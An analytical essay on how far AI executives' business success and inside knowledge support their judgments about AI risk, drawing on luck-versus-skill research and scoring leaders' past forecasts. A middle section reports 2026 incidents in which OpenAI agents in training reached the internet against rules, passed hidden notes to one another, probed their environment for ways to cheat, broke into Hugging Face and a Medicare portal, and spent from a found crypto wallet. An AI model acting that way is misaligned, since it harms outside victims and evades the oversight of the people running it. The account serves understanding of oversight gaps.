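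In business, customers' choices often depend on what others have already chosen. *The winner shouldn't take it all*, a Thinkers50 essay on Bill Gates, attributes much of Microsoft's extreme success to customers' need for compatible software, which turned an early lead into a much larger one. Nvidia has benefited similarly because programmers wrote AI software for its chips, and other programmers who wanted to use that software needed the chips too. The chips may well be the best available, but the gap between Nvidia's value and a rival's doesn't measure the gap in ability between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the rival's.

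Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* examined 45 years of data on more than 25,000 companies and found fewer than 350 with records that luck can't explain. A company had to spend at least ten years in the top tenth to stand out from chance. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is too young to pass that test, however able its leaders are.

A second success may add little evidence of good judgment if the first made it easier to achieve. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) describes two imaginary venture capital fund managers. Robin backs a winner early, becomes well known, attracts better start-ups and does well again. Grace's first investments all fail, but she then picks several winners from a poorer selection, and after six years the two funds are worth the same.

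In one version of the model, half of all managers are able. Able managers succeed at first 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. After a success those chances rise to 70 and 59.5 percent, because success brings money and attention, which help everyone but help weaker managers more. After a failure the chances fall to 50 and 20 percent. An observer who knows only that Robin's first investments succeeded should put the probability that she is able at 60 percent. Her second success raises it only to 64 percent. Grace, who failed first and then succeeded, ends up almost level with Robin at 62.5 percent. If weaker managers succeed after a failure only 5 percent of the time, Grace rises to 87 percent and is clearly the better choice.

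The numbers are invented, but Denrell and colleagues found the same pattern in data on Canadian ice hockey players and in an experiment on music downloads. By this reasoning, the most impressive part of Huang's record may be getting Nvidia through the 1990s. Its first chip sold badly and the company nearly went bankrupt, years before its reputation could bring in customers.

People who judge performance don't reliably correct for luck. Researchers examined more than 10,000 shots in European football that had hit the goalpost (University of Technology Sydney, 2019). Whether the ball then went in was a matter of chance, but evaluators tended to give the scorers too much credit. If football experts make this mistake, journalists will presumably also struggle to discount the effect of a favourable year for chip sales on an executive's success.

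### Bold forecasts that came true

Some founders are famous for a prediction that came true. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment rather than foresight. They derived this from a formal model, then compared it with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists.

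Suppose two forecasters are predicting a quantity that varies around an average of zero with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1. Both see the same signal, which equals the true value plus an error that varies just as much. Half the variation in the signal is noise, so the careful forecaster predicts half the signal's value. The careless one predicts the signal's full value, and his typical error is about 40 percent larger.

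Now suppose the true value turns out to be 2.5, a rare event. The careless forecaster had a 69 percent chance of predicting something above 2, whereas the careful one had a chance of about 7 percent. Anyone looking for the person who predicted the event is therefore ten times as likely to find the worse forecaster. His past predictions would show how unreliable he is, because at least seven in ten of those above 2 are wrong, but few people check them afterwards.

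The survey data fitted the model. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts, in which the well-known experts who had big successes by defying the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run. A critic on the investing blog Daily Speculations, who had worked on earlier forecasting studies, objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of accuracy was unlike any used before. Three calm years are weak evidence for a general law. The argument about false alarms does not depend on this data, but it applies only where bold forecasters overreact to their evidence, because a person with better evidence than everyone else will also make bold predictions and will be right more often.

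In the Harvard Business Review interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that when people seek an entrepreneur's advice after one great success, that success may be the only one among many failures. A better way to assess someone's judgment is to count all of their predictions, whether they are an executive who warned early about AI or one who dismissed an earlier scare that came to nothing.

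### Founders who succeed again

Founders who have succeeded once are more likely than other founders to succeed the next time, so success is not all luck. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital, and counts a company as successful if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year, location and other differences, it puts the success rate at 30.3 percent for founders who had succeeded before, 21.8 percent for those who had failed before and 20.9 percent for first-timers, so experience alone made almost no difference.

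Much of the advantage came from timing. Of the computer start-ups founded in 1983, 52 percent eventually went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. Founders who had chosen a good industry and year for their first company were more likely to do so again. This is the best evidence in the business literature that some founders are good at noticing when a technology is about to take off, and it counts in favour of executives who expected large language models to matter.

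Those founders also outperformed others in the same industry and year, but Gompers and colleagues did not attribute all of this to skill. Good engineers prefer to join a proven founder, and customers are more willing to buy from a company they expect to survive, so a founder's reputation can produce some of the success that seems to justify it. Backing from an experienced venture firm raised first-time founders' chances of success from 14.3 to 20.9 percent, but made almost no difference to founders who had already succeeded. They may have been skilled or well known enough to succeed without the help.

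Luck could still have played a large part in the success the study measured. About seven in ten previously successful founders did not take their next company public. About six in ten second companies were in the same industry as the first, so the results mostly describe people returning to a business they knew.

### Why some venture firms stay ahead

Some venture capital firms beat their rivals for decades. A study by Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar found a correlation of nearly 0.7 between the returns of one venture fund and the next fund from the same firm. Mutual funds, which buy shares on the open market, show almost no such persistence. This difference might suggest that venture capitalists have foresight that stockpickers lack.

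*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018; published in a journal in 2020) examined 46,013 investments made by American firms between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE, the business school where Samila worked. About one in five led to a public offering. Each additional public offering among a firm's first ten investments predicted a public offering rate about 1.6 percentage points (8 percent) higher on all its later investments. In an earlier summary published by the Tuck School of Business, *The Persistent Effect of Early Success* (2017), the researchers said the advantage lasted for as many as 60 further investments.

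The researchers then asked where the early success had come from. Other investors who backed companies at the same stage, in the same industry and state, and in the same year also tended to do well, so much of the early success came from investing in the right market at the right time. To exclude the effect of any talent for picking particular companies, the researchers predicted each investment firm's early results from those other investors' results alone. Early success measured this way led to just as much later success as the firm's actual early success did.

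When venture firms invested in industries and regions that were new to them, the early winners were no better than the rest at choosing the right place and time. Their early success did change which deals they were offered. Founders often choose their investors and prefer prestigious ones, and other venture firms like to invest alongside a winner. The successful firms joined larger groups of investors and bought in later, when it was easier to tell which start-ups were working. Mutual funds don't show the same persistent success, perhaps because nobody can get privileged access to shares on an open market.

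Nanda and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that found large and lasting differences between individual partners within the same firm. Those differences could reflect skill, but they could also reflect the partners' own reputations. The test on unfamiliar industries matters most for judging what investors know about AI risk, because it shows whether good judgment in one area carried over to another. Gompers and his co-authors found timing skill among founders, but most of the founders they studied had stayed in industries they knew or similar ones. Andreessen was already famous for Netscape when he and Ben Horowitz opened their venture firm in 2009, so the firm's later successes are partly his own doing and partly the result of opportunities that his fame could be expected to attract.

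### From business judgment to judgment about AI

Even when a founder's success reflects good judgment, it is judgment about business, not AI risk. Nobody has measured how strongly the two kinds of judgment are correlated, but a short calculation shows what different guesses would imply.

If founders' outcomes follow a bell curve, the most successful founder in 10,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above average. If outcome and business judgment correlate at 0.3, the best estimate of that founder's business judgment is 0.3 times 3.7, or about 1.1 standard deviations above average, which is good but not extraordinary. If business judgment in turn correlates at 0.3 with judgment about AI risk, the best estimate of the founder's judgment about AI risk is only about 0.33 standard deviations above average, which would put them ahead of 63 percent of founders.

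The correlations are illustrative, and a reader who thinks them too low can choose others.

| Correlation of outcome with business judgment | Correlation of business judgment with judgment about AI risk | Expected judgment about AI risk (standard deviations above average) | Percentile among founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 54th |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 63rd |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 71st |
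| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 82nd |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 97th |

The star founder remains exceptional only if both correlations are strong. When both are 0.3, star founders also differ from one another in their judgment about AI risk almost as much as founders in general do, and a star would have better judgment than a randomly chosen founder only 59 percent of the time.

A less spectacular result on a more relevant test would be better evidence of a person's judgment. Suppose some measure of research on AI safety correlates at 0.5 with judgment about AI risk. A researcher who barely made the top 5% on that measure would have an expected judgment score of 0.82, more than twice the star founder's. The two scores are measured from different averages, but there is no obvious reason to think the average founder knows more about AI safety than the average safety researcher.

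The calculation assumes that business success is evidence of a person's judgment about AI risk only because it is evidence of business judgment. That is wrong for someone like Amodei, whose years of research are separate evidence. It also assumes that ability rises in a straight line with success, but Denrell and Liu's simulation suggests that it may level off or fall at the top. However, Kell and Wai (2019) warned in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that studies confined to experts often miss real links between traits and skill, because everyone in the sample is already near the top. A survey of famous founders that found no link between wealth and wisdom about AI would therefore not prove that none exists among people in general.

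### When experience makes intuition reliable

Executives often appeal to instinct, and experienced people do sometimes know things that they can't fully explain. Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the quick and accurate decisions of fire commanders, worked out where they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regularities that a person could learn and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally can't. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone meets them, since people feel sure of their intuitions even when they had no opportunity to learn such regularities.

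Research on practice in the tradition of the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson sets a stricter standard for expertise. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* counts only superior performance that is measurable and reproducible. It rejects coaches' ratings of their own players, partly because another coach might rate them differently. A founder's reputation among investors is much the same kind of rating.

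Founding a company meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions only in part. A founder finds out quickly whether customers will pay a higher price or whether a new product works. But it takes years to see whether a whole company will succeed, and few people start many companies. In Gompers and his colleagues' sample, only 708 of the 8,753 founders started a second company with venture funding, on average more than five years after the first. Nobody can learn much about what makes companies succeed from two or three examples.

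Investors see many more companies, but they wait years to learn which ones succeed. Nanda and his co-authors ended their sample of investments in 2008 and followed the outcomes until 2016 to give companies time to succeed. Investors also influence the results they are trying to learn from. Kahneman and Klein recalled the story of a physician early in the twentieth century who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He was often right, because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself. A prestigious investor who helps a start-up by choosing it can likewise become convinced of being good at picking successful companies.

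Forecasting an AI catastrophe meets neither condition. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has had practice at seeing one approach. The systems also change from year to year, so a pattern learned from today's models may not hold for stronger ones. Incidents such as the summer's break-ins provide some feedback, but only on how current models misbehave. Safety researchers face this problem as well as executives, so listeners have reason to prefer arguments they can inspect to anyone's instinct.

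Forecasting can improve with practice on questions that soon have answers. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers competed to predict world events and were scored on accuracy. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes one account that the project beat a market of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25 or 30 percent. This appears to mean that the project's Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, was that much lower. The result suggests that scored practice can help a forecaster more than privileged information does.

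The benefit probably shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reported a study by the economist Marco Del Negro of professional forecasts made between 1982 and 2022. The forecasters were fairly accurate in the near term but overconfident about conditions a year or two later. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) studied average expectations in 89 countries over periods of up to ten years. It found that expectations were too extreme at every horizon, and that people overreacted to news when looking two or more years ahead. Economists have far more data on recessions than anyone has on AI catastrophe, so their record is a reason to distrust very confident claims about 2030, including Huang's estimate of zero.

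### Bets with a capped loss

Venture capitalists have practice in acting on small probabilities, which most people find hard. They need it because a few companies produce most of the returns, while complete losses are routine. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5 percent of companies funded by Y Combinator, the firm Altman once ran, account for over two-thirds of the value of all the companies it has funded.

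Suppose an investor puts \$1 million into a start-up that has a 2 percent chance of returning \$100 million and otherwise returns nothing. On average, the investor gets back \$2 million, twice the stake. If the investor makes 50 such independent bets, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and a single success doubles the whole fund. The investor can be wrong about nearly every start-up and still profit, because no bet can lose more than its stake.

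A venture capitalist doesn't need to know a startup's chance of success very precisely. If the payoff is a hundredfold, any chance above 1 percent justifies the bet. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 percent and someone who thinks it is 5 percent will both invest, and the outcome of one bet will hardly show which of them was closer. Venture capitalists can therefore have very successful careers without good calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. But the difference between 2 and 5 percent matters a great deal to a public deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

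The rule fails once the loss can exceed the stake and fall on other people. With the same odds and a stake of \$1 billion, the average profit is \$1 billion. If the product also has a one in a thousand chance of causing \$100 trillion of damage, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, the expected damage is \$100 billion, a hundred times the expected profit. Yet the investors' own calculation barely changes, because limited liability caps their loss at what they put in. For society, the expected damage outweighs the expected profit once the chance of disaster exceeds one in 100,000.

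A fair calculation would also count benefits to other people, which could be very large if AI helps to cure major diseases, as Amodei expects. Including them might reverse the result. But an investor's usual calculation omits both harms and benefits to other people, so years of doing it well don't teach the investor to weigh one against the other.

Averages are also less useful when a single loss can be irreversible. A venture fund can absorb 49 failures if the fiftieth bet pays off. But a society that takes a 1 percent risk of extinction 50 times has about a 40 percent chance of going extinct, and no gain from the other risks it took can make up for that. Investors who understand this have an advantage in thinking about such risks. Tallinn's profession, for example, may have made it easier for him to take a small chance of extinction seriously when other people treat it as zero.

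### Skills that do carry over

Executives have reliable business skills where they have made many similar decisions and soon learned the results. One such skill is judging whether engineers can build something. Chip designers simulate and test their work, and physical failures are hard to dispute. If Huang says that the industry can't supply enough chips and electricity for a certain model by a certain date, that is strong evidence. It helps in estimating how soon a dangerous model could exist, but has no direct bearing on what the model would do once it was running.

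Executives also know how safety measures would affect their companies' work. Amodei can estimate how much staff time Anthropic would need to host outside evaluators and how much a slower schedule would delay its next model. The heads of the big laboratories follow one another's prices, hiring and product launches closely, and the market corrects their mistakes within months. They are therefore worth hearing on whether rivals would keep to a voluntary agreement to slow down, while a machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into that question.

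It is less certain that executives judge new ideas well. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do. Performers who created acts predicted audiences' responses to other people's new acts more accurately than circus managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own. Circuses are very different from AI laboratories, but the result suggests asking the people who build models as well as those who manage them, and giving more weight to the builders' opinions of a competitor's system than to their opinions of their own.

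Musk has experience managing dangerous engineering. SpaceX lost its first three rockets before the fourth reached orbit in 2008, and its engineers learned from each failure what to fix. Huang's view that safety is mainly an engineering problem fits this method well. Learning from failures is probably a good way to handle AI faults that developers can find in tests or survive in use, but it would not help with a fault that first appeared in a system nobody could shut down.

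## Inside knowledge and the record of executives' forecasts

Whatever their business skill, leaders of frontier AI developers can see what their own companies have built months before outsiders can. If this early access helps them predict what AI will do next, Altman and Amodei deserve more credence on that subject than equally clever people outside the companies.

### What leaders can see first

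OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff could use the model for seven months before the public could. They had also known roughly what to expect before training ended, because they had trained much smaller models, measured how errors in predicting text shrank as computing power grew, and extended the curve. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power were enough to predict the final error accurately, but some practical abilities remained hard to predict. Staff could therefore forecast the model's overall performance but not everything it would be able to do.

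Companies also order chips and electricity long in advance. A chief executive who has signed the contracts knows roughly how much computing power the company will have in a year or two, and can use the same kind of curve to estimate how good its models will be by then. Outsiders can try the same calculation, but they have to guess at both the contracts and the curve.

Companies never release some of their models, including the one mainly responsible for July's attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was a research model for internal use only, comparable in scale to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release" model, which wrongly suggested to outsiders that customers would soon have it. A week later the company explained that the model was a prototype it had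 never intended to release.

### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government website that summer, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and the Australian government have since published dates that show how long the company knew about each incident before the public did.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave notes for one another and reach the internet against the rules | One team at OpenAI |
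| 19 June | An agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage | The security team, whose leaders were unaware of the agents' notes |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agent it was |
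| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own models and says so publicly | Everyone |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare break-in | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency in charge of Medicare | The agency, from the next day |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in | Everyone |

OpenAI had its first evidence of misbehaving agents about eight weeks before it told the public about the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites the company's technical report, which describes an alert on 27 June, more than three weeks before the disclosure. But nobody had yet realised where the misbehaviour would lead. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward five days later,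 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI was slower still to notice the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian body, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI noticed up to 54 days later, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited at least 29 days before telling Australia, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that.

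So OpenAI apparently had no inside knowledge of the break-in to share for most of the 83 days between the break-in and the email. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued a notice about the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian government system by then, but the directorate didn't know, and it seems OpenAI didn't either.

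Outsiders still depended on OpenAI for information after it told them about the breach. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese dated the break-in to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do.

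OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework in September, starting with the six described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By mid-October the list had grown to 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, an agent found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover this until September. The delays seem to be getting shorter, since OpenAI published the newest case, from 6 October, within ten days.

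On the same day, 6 October, Altman said that more cases would follow but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Only people inside OpenAI could check this claim when he made it. The company later labelled two of the next four cases "critical". That doesn't contradict him, but it suggests that incidents "less severe than Hugging Face" could still be serious.

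### How much of it reaches the top

A company's files can contain information that none of its leaders knows. OpenAI's logs recorded what its agents did and, in most cases, the reasoning they wrote down at the time. OpenAI says its staff reviewed these logs after July and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one training run, looking for ways to cheat. They also found that unauthorised messages between agents had increased. The evidence had existed since the spring, but nobody had searched for it.

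Even when staff notice a problem, they may not manage to tell everyone who needs to know. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages but did not get this across to the people who handled the July outage. Those people removed the message board by accident when they rebuilt the affected server, and the agents set up another within days. A chief executive is several steps further away and depends on what busy subordinates think is worth reporting. OpenAI's published account does not establish what Altman personally knew in June. Someone who wants to know how often models misbehave might learn more from an engineer who reads the logs than from the chief executive.

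Executives' inside knowledge is also limited to their own companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that, three days after OpenAI's first statement, other AI executives were publicly asking it for more details. They ran companies in the same business but had to wait for the August report like everyone else. Amodei therefore has an insider's authority on Anthropic's models but is a well-informed outsider on OpenAI's.

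Chip sellers and investors see less. In September Nvidia released software for controlling AI agents, and Justin Boitano, one of its vice presidents, said the software could have stopped the Hugging Face attack. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as prefacing this claim with "From what we know". Nvidia knows what its customers order, but they don't have to show it what their agents do in tests. Investors may get demonstrations, sales figures and sometimes a seat on the board, but they mostly see what the company decides to show them, usually because it wants their money.

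A company can also give outsiders access to inside information. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate how its models had behaved, and the two research organisations published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. They probably now know more about that episode than most technology executives do.

### What leaders say in private

Leaders may also hold back what they believe. Coxon wrote in his resignation posts that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately", as quoted in paddo's personal blog essay *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). If he is right, listeners who rely on public statements underestimate how worried these people are.

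Coxon had worked at both companies and was well placed to hear such talk, but he did not name or quote anyone. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what competition would lead it to do. He had given up his unvested Anthropic shares but still held equity in OpenAI.

Several colleagues backed him. Hubinger replied to the post about private fears and called it correct. In a reply that Zeteo reproduced, Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who had also worked at Google DeepMind, said the belief that AI could kill everyone was common among her peers. These replies are good evidence of what researchers believe but weaker evidence about executives, because none described a leader saying one thing to a journalist and another to staff.

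Amodei's public record doesn't fit the accusation well. In September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned, he said on stage that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. After the resignation, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. He may well speak more bluntly at work, as most people do, but it would be hard to show that he has been hiding his alarm.

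*The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an October Axios story that senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were planning for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI replied that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable. The private fear in this account is close to the one Amodei had published a month earlier, when he warned about a swarm of agents seizing the internet, and neither is a fear of extinction.

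### Twelve forecasts with deadlines

Choosing which forecasts to include can make an executive look foolish or prophetic, so it is fairer to set the rules first. A forecast counts here if it comes from the speaker's own public words, concerns what AI or self-driving systems would do, and had a deadline no later than the end of 2026. Each speaker has at most three forecasts counted. When the speaker gave a range of dates, the latest one is the deadline, and words such as "probably" or "may" don't excuse a miss. A forecast scores 1 if it had plainly come true by its deadline, a half if it had partly come true, and 0 otherwise, even if it came true later.

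Besides Musk, Amodei, Altman and Huang, the table includes two investors. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who backed OpenAI early. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher at OpenAI until 2024 and then started an investment fund.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | No such drive took place. An owner reported a coast-to-coast trip without intervening at the end of 2025 | 0 |
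| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Tesla had none. It began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car | 0 |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Models beat most people on many written tests but still failed at tasks that ordinary people find easy | 0 |
| Amodei, August 2023 | An hour's talk with a model could be "basically like" talking to "a generally well educated human" | August 2026 | Broadly true of the leading chatbots | 1 |
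| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Not across the industry, though Amodei said it was true within Anthropic | 0 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Many programmers still wrote some of their own | 0 |
| Altman, March 2021 | Programs will "read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2026 | Chatbots did both by 2023 | 1 |
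| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | True of some software teams, but of few other workplaces | ½ |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | AI solved open mathematical problems from January onwards | 1 |
| Huang, October 2017 | It will take "no more than 4 years to have fully autonomous cars on the road" | October 2021 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 1 |
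| Khosla, April 2017 | Radiologists will be "obsolete" in five years | April 2022 | Hospitals were still hiring them | 0 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Machines "will outpace" college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | End of 2026 | True of much desk work | 1 |

The total is 5½ out of 12. Seven of the forecasts came from people who ran a frontier developer at the time and were talking about AI models. This includes Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI in 2023. Those seven score 3½ out of 7, and the other five score 2 out of 5. With numbers this small, judging a single forecast differently could change the order, so the table neither supports nor refutes the idea that running a laboratory makes someone a better forecaster. The table also covers well-known forecasts, and people tend to remember bold ones, so it may include too many of those.

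The forecasts also differ in difficulty. Altman scores best partly because he promised less. His forecast that programs would read legal documents could be correct even if they read them badly. Huang's forecast about self-driving cars required only that some be driving somewhere, while Musk's required a million from one company within two years. The score alone doesn't show whether Huang understood the technology better or chose safer words.

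Musk's record shows that inside access does not guarantee accurate forecasts. As Tesla's chief executive, he could see every test result his engineers had, and no outsider knew the state of Tesla's software better. His forecasts for it were still years too early each time. He has also kept moving his dates for general AI. In January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by 2027 at the latest.

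Amodei's forecast about code is the most instructive of the twelve because he was nearly right about his own company, which he could observe directly. In October 2025 he said that the 90 percent figure had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. In January 2026 the company estimated that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of its code overall. At Google, which also builds frontier models and employs far more programmers, the share was about half in the autumn of 2025. The forecast could be counted as correct if Amodei meant only Anthropic, but he had said "the code", without any such limit, to an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that was thinking about the whole economy. He knew how good the next models would be, but his access did little to help him predict how quickly millions of programmers elsewhere would change their habits.

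Altman's 2021 essay errs in the opposite direction. He expected programs to do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions within the next decade, and to make new scientific discoveries in the decades after that. Millions of people had AI companions within a few years, and the discoveries began about five years after he wrote, before robots had taken over the assembly lines. Altman led a company that would do as much as any to bring this about, but he expected the steps in a different order.

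None of the twelve forecasts included a numerical probability, so their calibration can't be tested. "Probably" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent. Executives who want the public to be able to judge their foresight could publish a probability and a date for a dozen checkable events each year. Incentives might lead company leaders to prefer a confident early date.

### Researchers and trained forecasters

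People without inside access have mostly made the opposite mistake. They expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides the fullest evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The other 80 were mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The questions ranged from near-term results on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, to human extinction by 2100.

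In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. For four AI milestones, superforecasters had on average given about a 10 percent chance to the outcomes that occurred, and experts about 25 percent. One milestone was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The typical superforecaster expected an AI to achieve this in 2035, and the typical expert in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025.

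Laboratories' head start may be part of the explanation. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 while the tournament's participants were still debating future benchmark scores, so some OpenAI employees could have looked up part of the answer. Such access surely helps with forecasts six months or a year ahead.

An earlier contest produced an even larger error. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, hired professional forecasters to predict scores on two hard benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it solved about 50 percent. They underestimated progress again in a follow-up for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts' predictions had been further off than the forecasters'. That conflicts with the institute's result, where the experts did better on AI. Neither specialist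 knowledge nor forecasting practice seems to have protected people from underestimating progress.

Researchers also had trouble predicting dates. In a 2022 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by about 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, a new survey by the same group put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier.

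Eminent scientists have made similarly bad forecasts. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans, often with AI's help. Khosla made almost the same prediction a few months after Hinton and may have been following a real authority. Hinton knew more than almost anyone about how neural networks classify images, but his forecast also depended on the rest of a radiologist's job, and on hospitals, insurers and regulators.

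A few outsiders forecast AI progress very well. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at a small nonprofit, published a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw widespread chatbots, models that reason in written steps, and limits on the export of AI chips. He had no inside access when he wrote it, as OpenAI hired him the following year. This is one success, picked out afterwards from many such essays, but it shows that someone in 2021 could predict a good deal about AI's near future from published papers and careful thought.

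Newer panels are meant to fix the weaknesses of one-off surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same experts repeatedly to see who changes their mind and whether the change improved their forecasts. This matters because experts have long tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. The review leaves open whether today's shorter estimates reflect real learning or the same tendency.

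People who follow AI closely seem to have adjusted their forecasts. When the website AI Digest collected forecasts at the start of 2025 for the end of that year, the typical answers on several benchmarks were close to the results or slightly too high. But the AI companies' revenue was nearly twice what the same people forecast. Benchmark results are public and change every few weeks, so they give the quick, clear feedback forecasters need to learn. A chief executive would probably have forecast revenue better, at least for his own company.

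Executives who forecast general progress tended to expect it too early, while outsiders tended to expect it too late. When progress is fast, someone who always expects fast progress will look wise. Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars are a useful check on this, because he was just as optimistic about a technology that developed slowly.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

Even if all of Amodei's forecasts about what models can do had come true, it would still be unclear how far to believe him about a disaster. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is the chance that dangerously capable AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe by then if it exists. A good record on capabilities is evidence about someone's judgment of the first number, but people disagree far more about the second.

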